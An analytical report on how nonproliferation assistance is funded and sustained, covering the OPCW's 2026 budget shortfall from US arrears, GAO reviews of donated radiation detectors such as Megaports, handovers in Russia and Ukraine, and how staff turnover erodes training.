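In October 2026, the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the organisation had received less than 65% of the contributions due for the year. That left at least EUR 28 million unpaid. According to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн*, a Russian news report, she said that staff were drawing up emergency financial plans instead of doing their main jobs, and that the OPCW might have to cut its experts' work in Syria and its technical assistance to members.

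More money came in over the following weeks, but not enough. On Friday 20 November, Dallafior wrote to staff that the problem had become "particularly acute" because the OPCW's largest payer had not paid its 2026 contribution in full. She didn't name the United States. In a Reuters article, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) quoted the email and attributed the crisis largely to missing American payments.

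The following Monday, Dallafior told the annual conference of all OPCW members that governments had still not paid about EUR 20 million and that the OPCW had used up its reserve of EUR 8 million. The unpaid amount was a quarter of the assessed contributions and 24% of the total budget.

A rough calculation fits this account. If the OPCW spent its budget evenly through the year and EUR 20 million in contributions never arrived, its 2026 income would last until early October and its reserve until about 7 November. Actual spending is less even, but the calculation shows how an organisation that has received three quarters of its contributions can still run out of cash before the year ends.

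News reports gave two dates for the halt in operations, because Dallafior had announced one step and warned of another. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted her as saying that she had asked all divisions of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December and review their plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* quoted her warning, in the same speech, that unless the arrears arrived very soon, the OPCW would have to suspend its planned operations from 1 January 2027 to avoid defaulting on its financial obligations. That suspension could last until the money arrived.

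*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel's fuller version of the Reuters story, reports that the December pause included deployments to Syria and "activities partly funded through voluntary contributions, including capacity-building activities". The OPCW could therefore have postponed a course even after a donor had paid its full share.

The word "partly" probably explains why. A trust fund may pay for participants' flights and hotels, while the regular budget pays the official who selects them, the lawyer who checks the agreement with the host country and the trainer who teaches. If the regular budget can't cover its part, the donation can't be used until it can. Voluntary contributions let an organisation do more, but they usually depend on core staff paid for with other money.

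The pause also came as the OPCW was preparing for a busier 2027. Its members had approved 241 industrial inspections, up from 210 in 2026. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists an invitation of 14 October to African members to apply for a 2027 research fellowship on analysing toxins of biological origin. Two days later the Secretariat issued a tentative schedule of laboratory proficiency tests for 2027 and 2028. These plans may survive the review, but a laboratory already preparing for the fellowship or the tests would have had reason to worry.

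The United States didn't explain the missing payments. On 24 November a State Department spokesperson declined to discuss specific contributions to the OPCW but said the department valued the organization's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*, a Japanese repost of a news story. No US payment had been reported by 26 November.

### One payer and the reserve

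The United States owed EUR 17 million for 2026, about 21% of all assessed contributions. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons at George Mason University, told Reuters that it had paid only 20% of this as of October. ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian business news report, gives the same percentage, citing *The Washington Post*. The two reports may share a source. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, put the unpaid amount at about 17 million dollars, but it seems to have mistaken the whole bill for the unpaid part.

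If the 20% figure is right, the United States had paid EUR 3.4 million and owed EUR 13.6 million. Assuming that it paid nothing more before Dallafior's speech, the EUR 20 million shortfall divides as follows:

| Who owed the money | Unpaid (EUR million) | Share of the 2026 budget | Compared with the EUR 8 million reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.6 | 16% | 5.6 million more |
| All other members | 6.4 | 8% | 1.6 million less |
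| Total | 20.0 | 24% | 12.0 million more |

The reserve could have covered the debts of all the other late payers combined, but not the debt of the United States, unless the United States had paid at least another EUR 5.6 million between October and 23 November. The table also suggests that other governments more than halved their debts after the October warning, from at least EUR 14 million to about EUR 6 million.

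Since the 1980s the United States has paid its UN dues late in the calendar year, because it takes the money from a fiscal year that starts in October. A low payment by early October could be ordinary lateness rather than a deliberate refusal to pay. Dallafior's email of 20 November is better evidence of a serious problem, since by then the organisation was planning to stop work. But the email doesn't show whether the government meant to pay later or not at all.

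The crisis shows that assessed funding can fail, even though moving a programme into the regular budget is the usual remedy for dependence on donors. An important advantage of assessed funding is that a member that misses a payment still owes it, whereas a donor that ends a voluntary programme owes nothing afterwards. The surpluses for 2022 and 2023 suggest that much of the late money eventually arrives. But the legal obligation has little force in the short term, because under the Convention a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. For the United States that would be about EUR 34 million, well above its debt for 2026 alone.

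Dependence on one payer is a separate problem, and it can arise with either kind of money. Imagine an organisation of the OPCW's size that lives entirely on gifts from 40 donors, each giving the same amount. It could lose any three of them in a year and cover the gap from an EUR 8 million reserve. Its funding would have no legal backing at all, yet in that respect it would be safer than the OPCW was in 2026. (Real donors often cut their budgets at the same time, so the comparison flatters voluntary funding somewhat.)

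The UN's regular budget is even more concentrated. According to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026), the United States owes 22% of it and China 20%, and in July neither had paid in full. By then 119 of the UN's 193 members had paid, including India, which sent its $35 million in February. Because the United States and China together owe about two fifths of the budget, the UN can run short of money even when most members pay on time.

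The OPCW bases its members' shares on the UN's scale, so the United States is the largest payer in both. Ramanathan expected it to be about $1.8 billion in arrears to the UN at the end of 2026 if it paid nothing more. A single decision in Washington could interrupt all the training a country receives from several international organisations, though the country may think it has spread its risk by using more than one.

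### Why new gifts did not fill the gap

Several governments gave the OPCW extra money while it was running out of cash. El Balad reported that Germany gave EUR 1.4 million and Spain EUR 350,000 in November, but that both had earmarked the money for trust funds for purposes such as the Syria missions and training, so it couldn't cover the general operating deficit. El Balad cites no document for these amounts, so they are less certain than the figures from Dallafior's speech. The Sussex Harvard catalogue also lists an OPCW announcement of 2 November that Denmark was giving more than EUR 800,000, though the only purpose given in the title is to "enhance" the organisation's work.

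The three gifts total about EUR 2.6 million, or 13% of what members owed. Earmarking made them harder to use, but even without any conditions they would have kept the OPCW running for less than two weeks.

Britain had good reason to give to a named fund. FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October, put British contributions to the Syria trust fund at £3.5 million since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Inspectors had since found large quantities of chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared, and destroying them is expensive. A government that has already paid its own share may also be unwilling to cover a much richer one's unpaid bill, since doing so would reward late payment.

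An earmark can also protect training. If Germany or Spain gave money for courses, the OPCW can't spend it on December's salaries, so the money will still be there when the courses resume. But the OPCW can't use it to rehire the regular staff who organise them.

### A fall in voluntary income at the IAEA

The IAEA's voluntary monetary contributions fell by EUR 31.9 million (11.4%) in 2024, which implies a drop from about EUR 280 million to EUR 248 million. In percentage terms, the fall was less than half the OPCW's shortfall in 2026. It came before the change of government in Washington, so contributions can fall sharply without a political break.

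The fall did not affect every programme. The IAEA's figures on unrestricted gifts imply that contributions to its Nuclear Security Fund rose that year from about EUR 25 million to EUR 43 million, so other activities must have lost more than the overall fall. The IAEA could not simply have moved some of the nuclear security money to them, because donors earmark so much of what they give.

This kind of decline is also much harder to see from outside. When a member fails to pay an assessed contribution, everyone knows how much is missing because the member was billed for it. A donor that doesn't renew a grant leaves no debt for the organisation to announce, and a ministry hoping for a second course may never receive an invitation.

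### American cuts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States showed how quickly a donor can stop assistance it pays for directly. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Four days later the State Department extended the pause to most existing grants and contracts by telling its officers to issue stop-work orders. The first exemptions were mainly for emergency food aid and military financing to Israel and Egypt.

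Nonproliferation training was not on that first list. The Export Control and Related Border Security programme, through which the State Department trains foreign customs and licensing officials, was subject to the order unless it obtained a waiver. The department granted waivers over the following weeks, so one cannot tell from the order alone how much training was lost. One project could restart quickly while another in the same country stayed closed.

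A stop-work order takes effect much faster than a missed contribution. In 2026 the OPCW had months of warning, a reserve to spend and a conference where it could complain. A contractor running a border security course in January 2025 could receive an order to stop that same week. It couldn't count on payment for work done after the order, so it had a strong reason to send its trainers home.

In February 2025 Trump also ordered a review of US membership in and funding for all international organisations. His administration has since cut money for some UN agencies and left many assessed contributions unpaid. By October 2026 these disputes had reached arms control. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, wrote that they affected two leading nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had identified both as advancing American "national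 security, economic interests, and global stability". Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned that a halt in US funding was endangering efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

Stricker works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran, so concern about these cuts extended beyond people who generally favour international organisations. An agency that a donor calls useful can still lose its funding in a wider dispute over how much that donor should spend abroad. Assistance can also end for reasons unrelated to budgets, as most US nuclear security work in Russia did after 2014.

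Restarting training takes longer than stopping it. A contractor that has let its trainers go must hire new ones, agree new dates with the host ministry and ask it to nominate participants again. By then, some of the officials who were due to attend may have moved to other jobs.

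## Whether recipient states keep programmes running after handover

Most assistance is meant to end in a planned handover, which leaves the recipient state to fund and staff work that has so far cost it little. Much of the evidence on what happens afterwards comes from American programmes that gave other countries radiation detectors and security systems. GAO has examined these programmes repeatedly since the early 2000s.

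### From installation to the first full budget

Suppose a donor gives a country radiation detectors for its main seaport. The basic detector is a portal monitor, a pair of large panels that trucks drive between. An alarm sounds when a container gives off radiation. The monitor can't identify the material, so customs officers compare the alarm with the container's shipping papers and, if still unsure, check the container with a more precise instrument.

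During installation, the two governments sign an agreement, the donor's engineers survey the port, contractors lay foundations and cables, and instructors train the first officers. During the supported operation that follows, local officers run the detectors while the donor pays for repairs and calibration and sends people to check that everything works. The host country usually pays the officers' wages from the start. At the transfer, it also becomes responsible for the equipment and all the remaining running costs.

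The first full budget year after the transfer can lack maintenance money because the budget request may be due before the transfer happens. If the customs service sends its request to the finance ministry in May for a year that starts in January, and the transfer happens in September, somebody needed to ask for maintenance money four months before the country owned the equipment. If nobody did, the service has to take the money from something else or wait another year. The detectors may work well in the meantime, but if a part breaks, there is no contract to replace it.

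### How a gift becomes a yearly bill

GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) cites a US Department of Energy estimate that equipping a typical foreign border crossing with detectors and communications cost about $1 million. The example below uses that figure, but its other numbers are illustrative: upkeep costs 10% of the purchase price each year, the donor pays for the first three years, the equipment lasts ten years, and the recipient's customs service has $400,000 a year for all its equipment.

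| Period | Donor pays | Recipient pays | Share of recipient's equipment budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Years 1–3, each year | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Years 4–10, each year | $0 | $100,000 | 25% |
| Year 11, with new equipment | $0 | $1,100,000 | 275% |

Over the ten years the donor spends $1.3 million and the recipient $700,000, so the recipient pays 35% of the total cost of the donation. Upkeep for one crossing takes a quarter of the recipient's equipment budget. Each additional crossing the donor equips adds to the upkeep, and with five crossings it exceeds the whole budget.

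Extending the donor's support from three years to five would save the recipient $200,000, but the recipient would still face the same $100,000 annual bill from year six. Equipment that cost 5% a year to maintain would help more, because it would halve the bill for as long as it lasted. Neither change would pay for the replacement in year 11, so the recipient would still have to save for it or find another donor.

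Rich countries also have disputes over who pays for upkeep. According to Defense Daily's *Port Official Says Feds Want Ports To Pick Up Sustainment Costs*, US Customs and Border Protection has tried to persuade American port authorities to pay to maintain monitors that the federal government bought after the September 2001 attacks.

### The Megaports Initiative

The largest test of this kind of handover was the Megaports Initiative, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, started in 2003. The NNSA installed radiation detectors at foreign seaports, trained local officers, paid for about three years of maintenance and then transferred everything to the host country. It had spent about $850 million by the end of 2011 and had finished 42 of a planned 100 ports by August 2012.

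The main outside account is GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012). GAO's auditors visited eight ports in Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Panama and Spain, and collected NNSA's estimates of how much of the container traffic each equipped port scanned. The table covers the ports where the transfer date for at least some of the equipment had passed before the report came out in October 2012.

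| Port | Began operating | Transfer | Estimated share of containers scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, Netherlands | April 2004 | October 2007 | 70% |
| Piraeus, Greece | August 2004 | October 2007 | 80% |
| Antwerp, Belgium | April 2007 | January 2010 | 73% |
| Southampton, United Kingdom | October 2007 | June 2010 (closed) | 0% |
| Zeebrugge, Belgium | April 2009 | September 2010 | 75% |
| Algeciras, Spain (portal monitors) | March 2006 | December 2010 | 9% |
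| Caucedo, Dominican Republic | September 2008 | September 2011 | 99% |
| Balboa, Panama | September 2008 | December 2011 | 20% |
| Manzanillo International Terminal, Panama | September 2008 | December 2011 | 10% |
| Cartagena, Colombia | September 2008 | April 2012 | 33% |
| Kingston, Jamaica (first terminal) | June 2009 | June 2012 | 85% (whole port) |
| Singapore | April 2006 | June 2012 | 14% |
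| Kaohsiung, Taiwan | September 2009 | September 2012 | 98% |
| Puerto Cortés, Honduras | April 2007 | September 2012 | 100% |

Several of these figures come from a programme plan written in 2011, so for ports transferred in late 2011 or 2012 they probably describe operation while the United States was still paying. Only the first six rows give much evidence of what happened after a transfer, and all six ports were in the European Union. Four were scanning between 70% and 80% of their containers. In 2012 it was too early to know how poorer countries would manage.

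A port can scan a low share of its containers for reasons other than neglect. Algeciras and Singapore mostly move containers from one ship to another, and those containers never pass through a gate where a fixed monitor could scan them. The installation at Southampton closed when a joint trial with the United States ended, and the British border agency moved one of the monitors to another port. Britain had its own radiation screening programme by then, so it may have lost very little. NNSA still counted Southampton among its 42 completed ports.

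In Panama, customs officials told GAO that they scanned less than 1% of the traffic at their four equipped ports, well below even NNSA's estimates. The officials supported the programme, but NNSA had placed the monitors next to equipment for inspecting suspicious containers bound for the United States, so few other containers passed them. NNSA called this a first step, but operators at two of the terminals then refused to scan more because they saw no economic benefit. Even if Panama had paid every maintenance bill on time, the monitors would have scanned very little of the traffic.

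Seven of the eight ports that GAO visited made limited use of the more precise instruments that identify what triggered an alarm. At one port, the monitors raised about 200 alarms a day, and officers sent two or three containers for a second scan. Officers at American ports must do a second scan for every alarm. NNSA replied that checking every alarm would hold up trade and that it had taught its partners to choose which ones to check, since bananas, fertiliser and ceramic tiles also trigger alarms. Assuming a second scan takes 20 minutes, doing 200 a day would also take about 67 hours of work, or more than eight officers doing nothing else. GAO's worry is also reasonable, because smugglers can falsify shipping papers.

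Officials in all five countries described trouble recruiting, keeping or paying the people who ran the detectors. In one Caribbean country, American officers in the next room heard alarms go unanswered for between several hours and a week. That country later hired new staff. Officials in Panama and the Dominican Republic, where the port of Caucedo was scanning nearly everything, worried about the cost of operating and maintaining the detectors after the transfer.

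Sri Lanka and Colombia asked for extensions, Thailand negotiated a longer transition, and NNSA expected that Bangladesh, Djibouti and Kenya would still need help after their three years ended. A senior official at a global terminal company told GAO that he doubted countries would carry on if the initiative ended, and that his company was already looking into the cost of removing the equipment. He had an interest in the matter because scanning can slow a terminal down, but companies like his also decide where trucks go, so they can make a detector useless without switching it off.

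The US administration's budget proposal for 2013 would have cut the initiative from $132.7 million to $19.6 million. NNSA suspended talks with 17 countries and cancelled planned installations in five others. It paid for up to three years of maintenance in advance for some countries that already had detectors, so that it could keep its promises to them on a smaller budget. This was a sensible precaution that donors could take more often.

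### What happened to the ports later

NNSA finished a plan for sustaining its detectors in October 2012, the month GAO published its report. It then merged the initiative into a wider programme against nuclear smuggling and began to count how many sites its partner countries were sustaining themselves. According to the web page for GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, NNSA used this count in the 2014, 2015 and 2016 fiscal years, and GAO closed the recommendation. The count was the right measure, but the page doesn't give the results, so it doesn't show how many ports were still scanning.

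NNSA's most expensive machines included four vehicles that drive over stacks of containers and scan them, which it bought in 2008 for about $18 million. It couldn't find a use for two of them, so it never sent them to a port and took them apart to supply spare parts for those already in service. A port in the Bahamas was due to take over one of these vehicles in 2014, and a recipient can't easily buy parts for a machine that exists in such small numbers.

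### Detectors at land borders

Before Megaports, several American agencies had given detectors to border guards with much less planning for the period after handover. GAO reported in 2006 that 36 countries had received equipment since 1994, through seven programmes that had spent about $178 million. Its auditors visited six of these countries. At one crossing in Georgia, they saw guards checking vehicles with a handheld detector that nobody had calibrated since 1997, although the manufacturer recommended yearly calibration.

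In 2002 the Department of Energy agreed to maintain the portal monitors and X-ray vans that other American agencies had installed in 23 countries, but the agreement left out handheld instruments. No agency was responsible for maintaining the approximately 1,000 handheld instruments that the State Department had supplied, and many were in disrepair. The State Department's advisers abroad were supposed to keep track of equipment, but five of the nine GAO spoke to didn't know that this was part of their job.

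The Department of Energy found that much of the larger equipment was damaged too, and had to replace it or make major repairs. Even then, some faults went unattended for months. The department decided that the X-ray vans weren't essential to its mission and planned to stop maintaining them after 2007. By then the donor had resumed paying for upkeep that recipients should have been preparing to fund, and was cutting part of it for its own budget reasons.

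Two countries fell outside this arrangement. American restrictions on aid to Belarus prevented the department from servicing 38 portal monitors there, and GAO reported that their condition was unknown. Turkey asked the department to stop maintaining 41 monitors, but GAO doesn't give Turkey's reasons. The government may have taken over the work itself, which would be a success, or it may no longer have wanted foreign technicians at its borders.

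Corruption makes durability harder to judge, because a bribed guard can switch off a working detector or ignore its alarm. American officials were concerned about this in several countries, although the smuggling case that GAO cited involved a Russian customs agent who lost his job in 2004 for helping a smuggling ring. To make bribery harder, the donors linked border posts to regional and national command centres, so that more than one official would see each alarm, and in some places put detectors on both sides of a border. These measures also raise the recipient's costs after handover. A linked post is much harder to run because it depends on a data link, a server and a staffed second office as well as a portal monitor and electricity.

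### Nuclear security in Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had huge stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and little money to guard them. From the early 1990s the United States spent more than $1 billion improving security at Russian nuclear sites. It paid for fences, surveillance cameras and equipment to track and account for nuclear material, and it trained site staff. By 2010 the work covered 25 sites. The United States also helped Russia improve its national arrangements, such as the protection of nuclear material in transit.

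Russia was meant to gradually take over running and paying for these systems. American law called for it to bear sole responsibility from 1 January 2013. In 2010, GAO warned that this was unlikely because the remaining upgrades and the transfer both needed more time, and it questioned how committed Russia's leaders were. Congress moved the date to January 2018. It could stop American payments then, but had no way to make Russia replace them.

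Official counts of progress could also make Russia's task look smaller than it was. GAO reported in 2007 that the Department of Energy called a building "secured" once it had received limited upgrades, even if more comprehensive ones were still to come. Russia also refused the department access to two sites with large amounts of nuclear material, and people outside Russia knew little about security there.

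The main legal agreement for the work expired in June 2013. Cooperation continued under another agreement until December 2014, when Russia ended nearly all of it in response to American sanctions over Ukraine. Congress has since largely barred NNSA from paying for new work in Russia. The United States therefore helped with the handover for about three years less than it had expected.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found signs that Russian sites were receiving money for security, but interviewees thought this was unlikely to make up for the lost American support. Experts outside government thought the sites had probably maintained their defences against outsiders but probably weren't doing enough to prevent theft by their own employees. Managers can easily see fences and cameras, but preventing insider theft depends more on daily routines, such as checking inventories and never letting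 one person handle material alone, which can lapse without anyone noticing.

These are the informed opinions of American officials, US laboratory staff and independent experts whom GAO interviewed. None of them had recent access to the sites, and Russia refused to let GAO speak to Russian officials. Russia also didn't need to match American spending dollar for dollar, since much of that money had paid for finished construction. Still, Russia had a nuclear industry, trained engineers and an obvious interest in keeping its own plutonium safe. If informed observers doubt that such a country replaced the missing money, there is little reason to assume that a poorer one would.

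Both governments would now find it hard to restore the old arrangement. *Future Nonprolieration Partnerships With Russia Will be Different, if Any Exist* (2020), in the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, quotes GAO's view that future cooperation would mainly involve training and sharing information, with little direct support for upgrades.

### Ukraine and transfer during a war

Ukraine is a harder place to plan a handover, because the war can destroy equipment faster than a budget could replace it. Tabirian (2016) reported in *NNSA Sent Millions in Replacement Nuclear Smuggling Detection Tech to Ukraine* that fighting between the government and separatists had destroyed 29 portal monitors. NNSA sent the border guards an emergency shipment worth about $2.3 million.

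After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Congress gave NNSA another $161.3 million for work related to the war. According to GAO's *Ukraine* (2025), NNSA had already transferred some of its projects to Ukrainian organisations. It had equipped and trained 19 teams to collect evidence after a nuclear incident, and taught Ukrainians to train others. It had also handed over a course that prepares local officials to protect civilians in a nuclear emergency, and the Ukrainian partner was adding the course to its standard curriculum.

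These early transfers mostly involved skills and teaching materials, which cost little each year as long as the instructors stay. Equipment will be harder to keep running. NNSA planned to hand over border detectors in 2028. For sites that hold radioactive material and for a network of radiation sensors, it said only that handover would follow the end of the conflict or a more stable security situation. It had already handed over management of some sensor data, along with 30 three-year user licences. If the licences started when the training took place, in November 2024, Ukraine will have to renew them around the end of 2027.

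NNSA had no formal transition plan for the work it still meant to hand over. Its officials said they couldn't predict how long the war would last or what Ukraine would be able to afford. Because the country was under martial law, they were also working with different agencies from the ones that would be responsible in peacetime. Officials who are now learning to run a sensor network may have to hand it to another ministry when the war ends.

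GAO accepted that the timing was uncertain but recommended writing the plans anyway and revising them as conditions changed. The Department of Energy agreed. Even without a date, a plan could state which agency will own each detector, what upkeep costs, and what conditions must be met before American support ends. Knowing the upkeep cost would help the Ukrainian agencies start requesting the money.

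NNSA regularly assessed whether its partners were ready to take over. Its programme for border detectors used five yes-or-no questions, about procedures, operation, training, maintenance and evaluation. As GAO describes them, none covered who was paying, so a border service could pass on all five while the United States paid the whole maintenance bill. The programme for radioactive sources did ask whether each site had someone responsible for budget planning and was "paying for costs previously covered" by the American office. The question about payment comes closest to showing whether a handover will work.

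### Programmes that recipients took over

Some recipients went on to buy more equipment themselves. At Rotterdam, the Dutch government bought more than 40 portal monitors to replace four American ones, enough to scan all imports and exports. Spanish customs told GAO that the American project had given them a basis for radiation scanning. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Spain bought handheld detectors for its airports and scanning equipment for six more seaports.

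The Netherlands and Spain are rich, which partly explains this. But their governments also had a reason to want the detectors apart from American fears of nuclear terrorism. Fukushima had made contaminated imports an immediate concern, and Belgian customs stopped 15 contaminated containers from Japan. Spanish officers found improperly discarded medical isotopes, and Jamaican officers found radioactive scrap metal. A finance minister who doubts that anyone will smuggle plutonium through the port may still pay to keep radioactive scrap out of the country's steel.

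The Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia's capital, is a better test because Georgia is much poorer. The United States built this high-security biological laboratory under a programme to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Georgia commissioned it in 2011, and it opened fully in 2013. By 2018 the Georgian government had taken over its running costs, though the United States continued to pay for some research there. Losing American money would therefore still harm the laboratory's work, but the laboratory no longer needed that money to stay open.

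The centre belongs to Georgia's National Center for Disease Control and Public Health, a state agency with several hundred employees, a legal duty to track infectious diseases and a place in the health ministry's budget. The centre is the country's main reference laboratory, which tests samples that other laboratories can't identify, and it also trains graduate students. When Covid-19 reached Georgia in 2020, the centre was essential to the country's testing. If the government had stopped funding it, Georgia would have lost a public health service that doctors and patients needed immediately, as well as a defence against biological weapons.

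The detector that GAO's auditors found uncalibrated since 1997 was also in Georgia. It is an imperfect comparison with the laboratory, because the Georgian state was much weaker in the 1990s and a handheld instrument is easier to forget than a building. But the detector had no maintenance budget, and a guard could keep using it without knowing it was inaccurate. At the laboratory, hospitals waiting for results would soon complain if an important instrument developed a fault.

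A legal mandate helped the laboratory because the agency that ran it already had to do the work. At the Panamanian ports, customs officials wanted to scan more, but private terminal operators could refuse. A law requiring terminals to let customs scan a certain share of containers might have achieved more than another donated machine. However, the law would have had a drawback, because Panama's terminals compete for business with ports in other countries.

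The evidence that recipients look after what they help pay for is fairly weak. NNSA believed that sharing the cost gave countries a sense of ownership, and eight of them contributed an estimated $44 million at 15 ports. Belgium contributed about $17 million, and its two ports were scanning about three quarters of their containers after the transfer. But Caucedo, in the Dominican Republic, was scanning 99% with no formal cost-sharing agreement, while Algeciras had an agreement and was scanning only 9%. A port's layout affects how much of its traffic is scanned, and GAO couldn't verify the contributions. Governments that were willing to pay may also have been the ones that already wanted the detectors.

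Locally made equipment may also help a state keep a programme running. China agreed to take part at one port on the condition that NNSA buy Chinese detectors. GAO took this as a sign of weak commitment, while NNSA argued that local equipment could make the programme easier to sustain. NNSA is more convincing on upkeep, since a domestic manufacturer can supply parts and technicians without a foreign grant. But China also declined to share its scanning data, so the United States had no consistent way of knowing whether anyone was using the detectors.

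Few of these programmes had an income of their own, although a port could create one fairly easily. In the illustrative example above, upkeep cost $100,000 a year, which a port handling 500,000 containers a year could cover with a fee of 20 cents on each. Shipping companies would be much more concerned about inspections delaying their ships than about such a small fee.

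## How staff turnover erodes training

A fee on containers can pay to repair a radiation monitor, but the monitor is of little use once the officers who can interpret its alarms have moved to other jobs. Organisations usually report how many people they have ever trained, but the number still doing the work a few years later can be much smaller.

### Why trained officials leave

Many governments move officials on purpose. A National Authority is often an office in the foreign ministry, where diplomats typically change posts every two to four years. Customs services rotate officers because someone who spends years at the same gate may become friendly with the smugglers who use it. The Revised Arusha Declaration (2003), the World Customs Organization's main statement on corruption, recommends rotating officers' assignments. A donor may want trained officers to stay at one port for a decade,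 but that would weaken the customs service's protection against bribery.

Where postings have a fixed length, the timing of a course matters. If postings last three years and the ministry nominates someone at random, that person will have 18 months left on average to use the training. Nominating only new arrivals would roughly double that time at almost no cost.

Elections tend to remove people in more senior posts. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that the Influential Visitors Programme, which tries to advance stalled draft laws, briefed four decision-makers from one country in the year to July 2025. If all four owe their jobs to the same government, one election could remove them before parliament votes on the draft law.

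Losing trained people to better-paid jobs is a particular problem with technical staff. The OPCW's Associate Programme teaches chemists and engineers to work in modern chemical plants, which also makes them more attractive to the companies that own such plants. The OPCW competes for them too. In its *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), members asked for the programme to help prepare potential applicants for inspector jobs.

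In a very small office, one resignation can take away all the expertise. Well-funded organisations face this risk too. According to the OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2017), the database that the OPCW uses to identify chemicals had a single administrator and no alternate. A ministry with two people working on the treaty is unlikely to have better backup.

Some trainees never use the course because their jobs have nothing to do with it. The OPCW surveyed people who had attended its chemical safety and security courses between 2022 and 2024, and 95% of respondents said the content was significantly or very significantly relevant to their work. This suggests that poor selection isn't the main problem on those courses. But the OPCW doesn't give the number of respondents with these results, and people who attended for the free trip would be less likely to fill in the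 survey.

### How quickly a trained group shrinks

If a fixed share *a* of trained people leave each year, the share remaining after *t* years is (1 − *a*)^*t*. If a quarter leave each year, 75% remain after one year, 56% after two and 24% after five. Half have left after about 2.4 years.

Repeated training can replace the people who leave. If a country trains *T* people every year and loses a fraction *a* of its trained staff each year, the number of trained staff after each round eventually settles at *T*/*a*. With ten new people a year and a loss rate of 25%, the number settles at forty, because a quarter of forty is ten. If the courses stop, the forty fall to thirty after a year and to about nine or ten after five years.

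| Share leaving each year | Share remaining after five years | Years until half have left | Trained staff sustained by training ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 23 | 333 |
| 10% | 59% | 6.6 | 100 |
| 25% | 24% | 2.4 | 40 |
| 40% | 8% | 1.4 | 25 |

By the same formula, poor selection also reduces the number of trained staff a country can sustain. If four of every ten trainees go back to jobs where they don't use the course, the country effectively trains six people a year and sustains 24. Selecting only people who will use the course would add 16 trained staff without more courses or higher salaries.

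The Associate Programme takes one person from each participating country per round. Its 639 participants came from 124 countries over 26 rounds, so each country has sent about one person every five years on average. If 25% of trained staff leave each year, that rate sustains an average of 0.8 trained people per country, and if 10% leave, it sustains two. The programme alone can't keep a National Authority staffed, though it may still be worthwhile because it teaches skills that a one-week seminar can't.

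### Training one person or four

If 25% of trained officials leave each year, a country that trains one official has a 24% chance of still having that person after five years. If it trains four, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − 0.75^5)^4, or about 66%. After two years, the chances are 56% with one trained official and 96% with four.

This calculation assumes that the four leave independently, but people who work in the same office often leave for the same reason, such as a reorganisation or a pay freeze. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the government closes the office and disperses its staff, and that individual departures bring each person's total annual chance of leaving to 25%. The chance that any trained staff remain after five years is still 24% if one person was trained, but if four were trained it falls from 66% to about 51%. Training more people in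 that office could never raise it above 59%, the chance that the office itself survives the five years.

The remedy is to train people in several offices, for example two in the National Authority, one in customs and one in the industry ministry. But when the National Authority's staff leave, the customs officer can't simply take over its declarations.

### What is known about actual loss rates

The 25% rate is only an illustration. The evidence on turnover in National Authorities in the OPCW's 2025 overview consists of complaints from "a few" members. They listed it among their difficulties in assessing and reporting on their own implementation, along with too few staff, poor record-keeping and a lack of technical expertise.

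Changes in what governments report provide better, though indirect, evidence. Some members described their legislation as less complete in 2025 than they had in earlier years, and some of these corrected their answers after the Secretariat contacted them. Parliaments rarely repeal laws against chemical weapons, so most likely whoever filled in the form didn't know which laws the country had already passed. The OPCW attributes the discrepancies partly to governments' inadequate systems for retaining knowledge. A new official who inherited no files could make this kind of mistake, but so could an experienced official who was careless.

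The countries that most need help are also the least likely to reply when contacted. Of the 27 members with no reported legislation, only nine answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, compared with 127 of the other 166. Turnover may contribute, since a request addressed to someone who has left can easily go unanswered. But a government that hasn't passed the law in almost thirty years may not consider it important.

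Turnover can differ greatly between customs services. GAO reported in 2018 that US Customs and Border Protection had lost only about 3% of the officers at its ports of entry each year from 2013 to 2017, but these are secure federal jobs with good pensions. The figure measures departures, so an officer who moves from cargo inspection to passport control may still count as retained. GAO's account of staffing trouble at the Megaports sites gave no comparable loss rates.

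The OPCW says it follows participants' careers after they finish its programmes. This information could show how long the benefits of training last, and would be much more useful than participants' end-of-course ratings, which the OPCW's annual report charts for many events.

### Training people to teach others

Training trainers can slow the loss considerably. A customs officer might return from a course and teach five colleagues straight away, then another five every year until leaving. If each person has a 25% chance of leaving each year, the expected number of trained colleagues still in post rises to about eight after two or three years and is still about seven after five. If a visiting instructor had taught five people once, only about one would remain after five years.

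These are averages. The officer has a one in four chance of leaving before the second course, in which case the numbers fall as quickly as after any other training. Even on average, only three of the colleagues would remain after ten years. To keep the teaching going, each trainer has to train at least one successor before leaving, which at this loss rate means one new trainer every four years. A separate OPCW programme on protection against chemical weapons could help supply successors, since it trains selected graduates of its advanced course as instructors.

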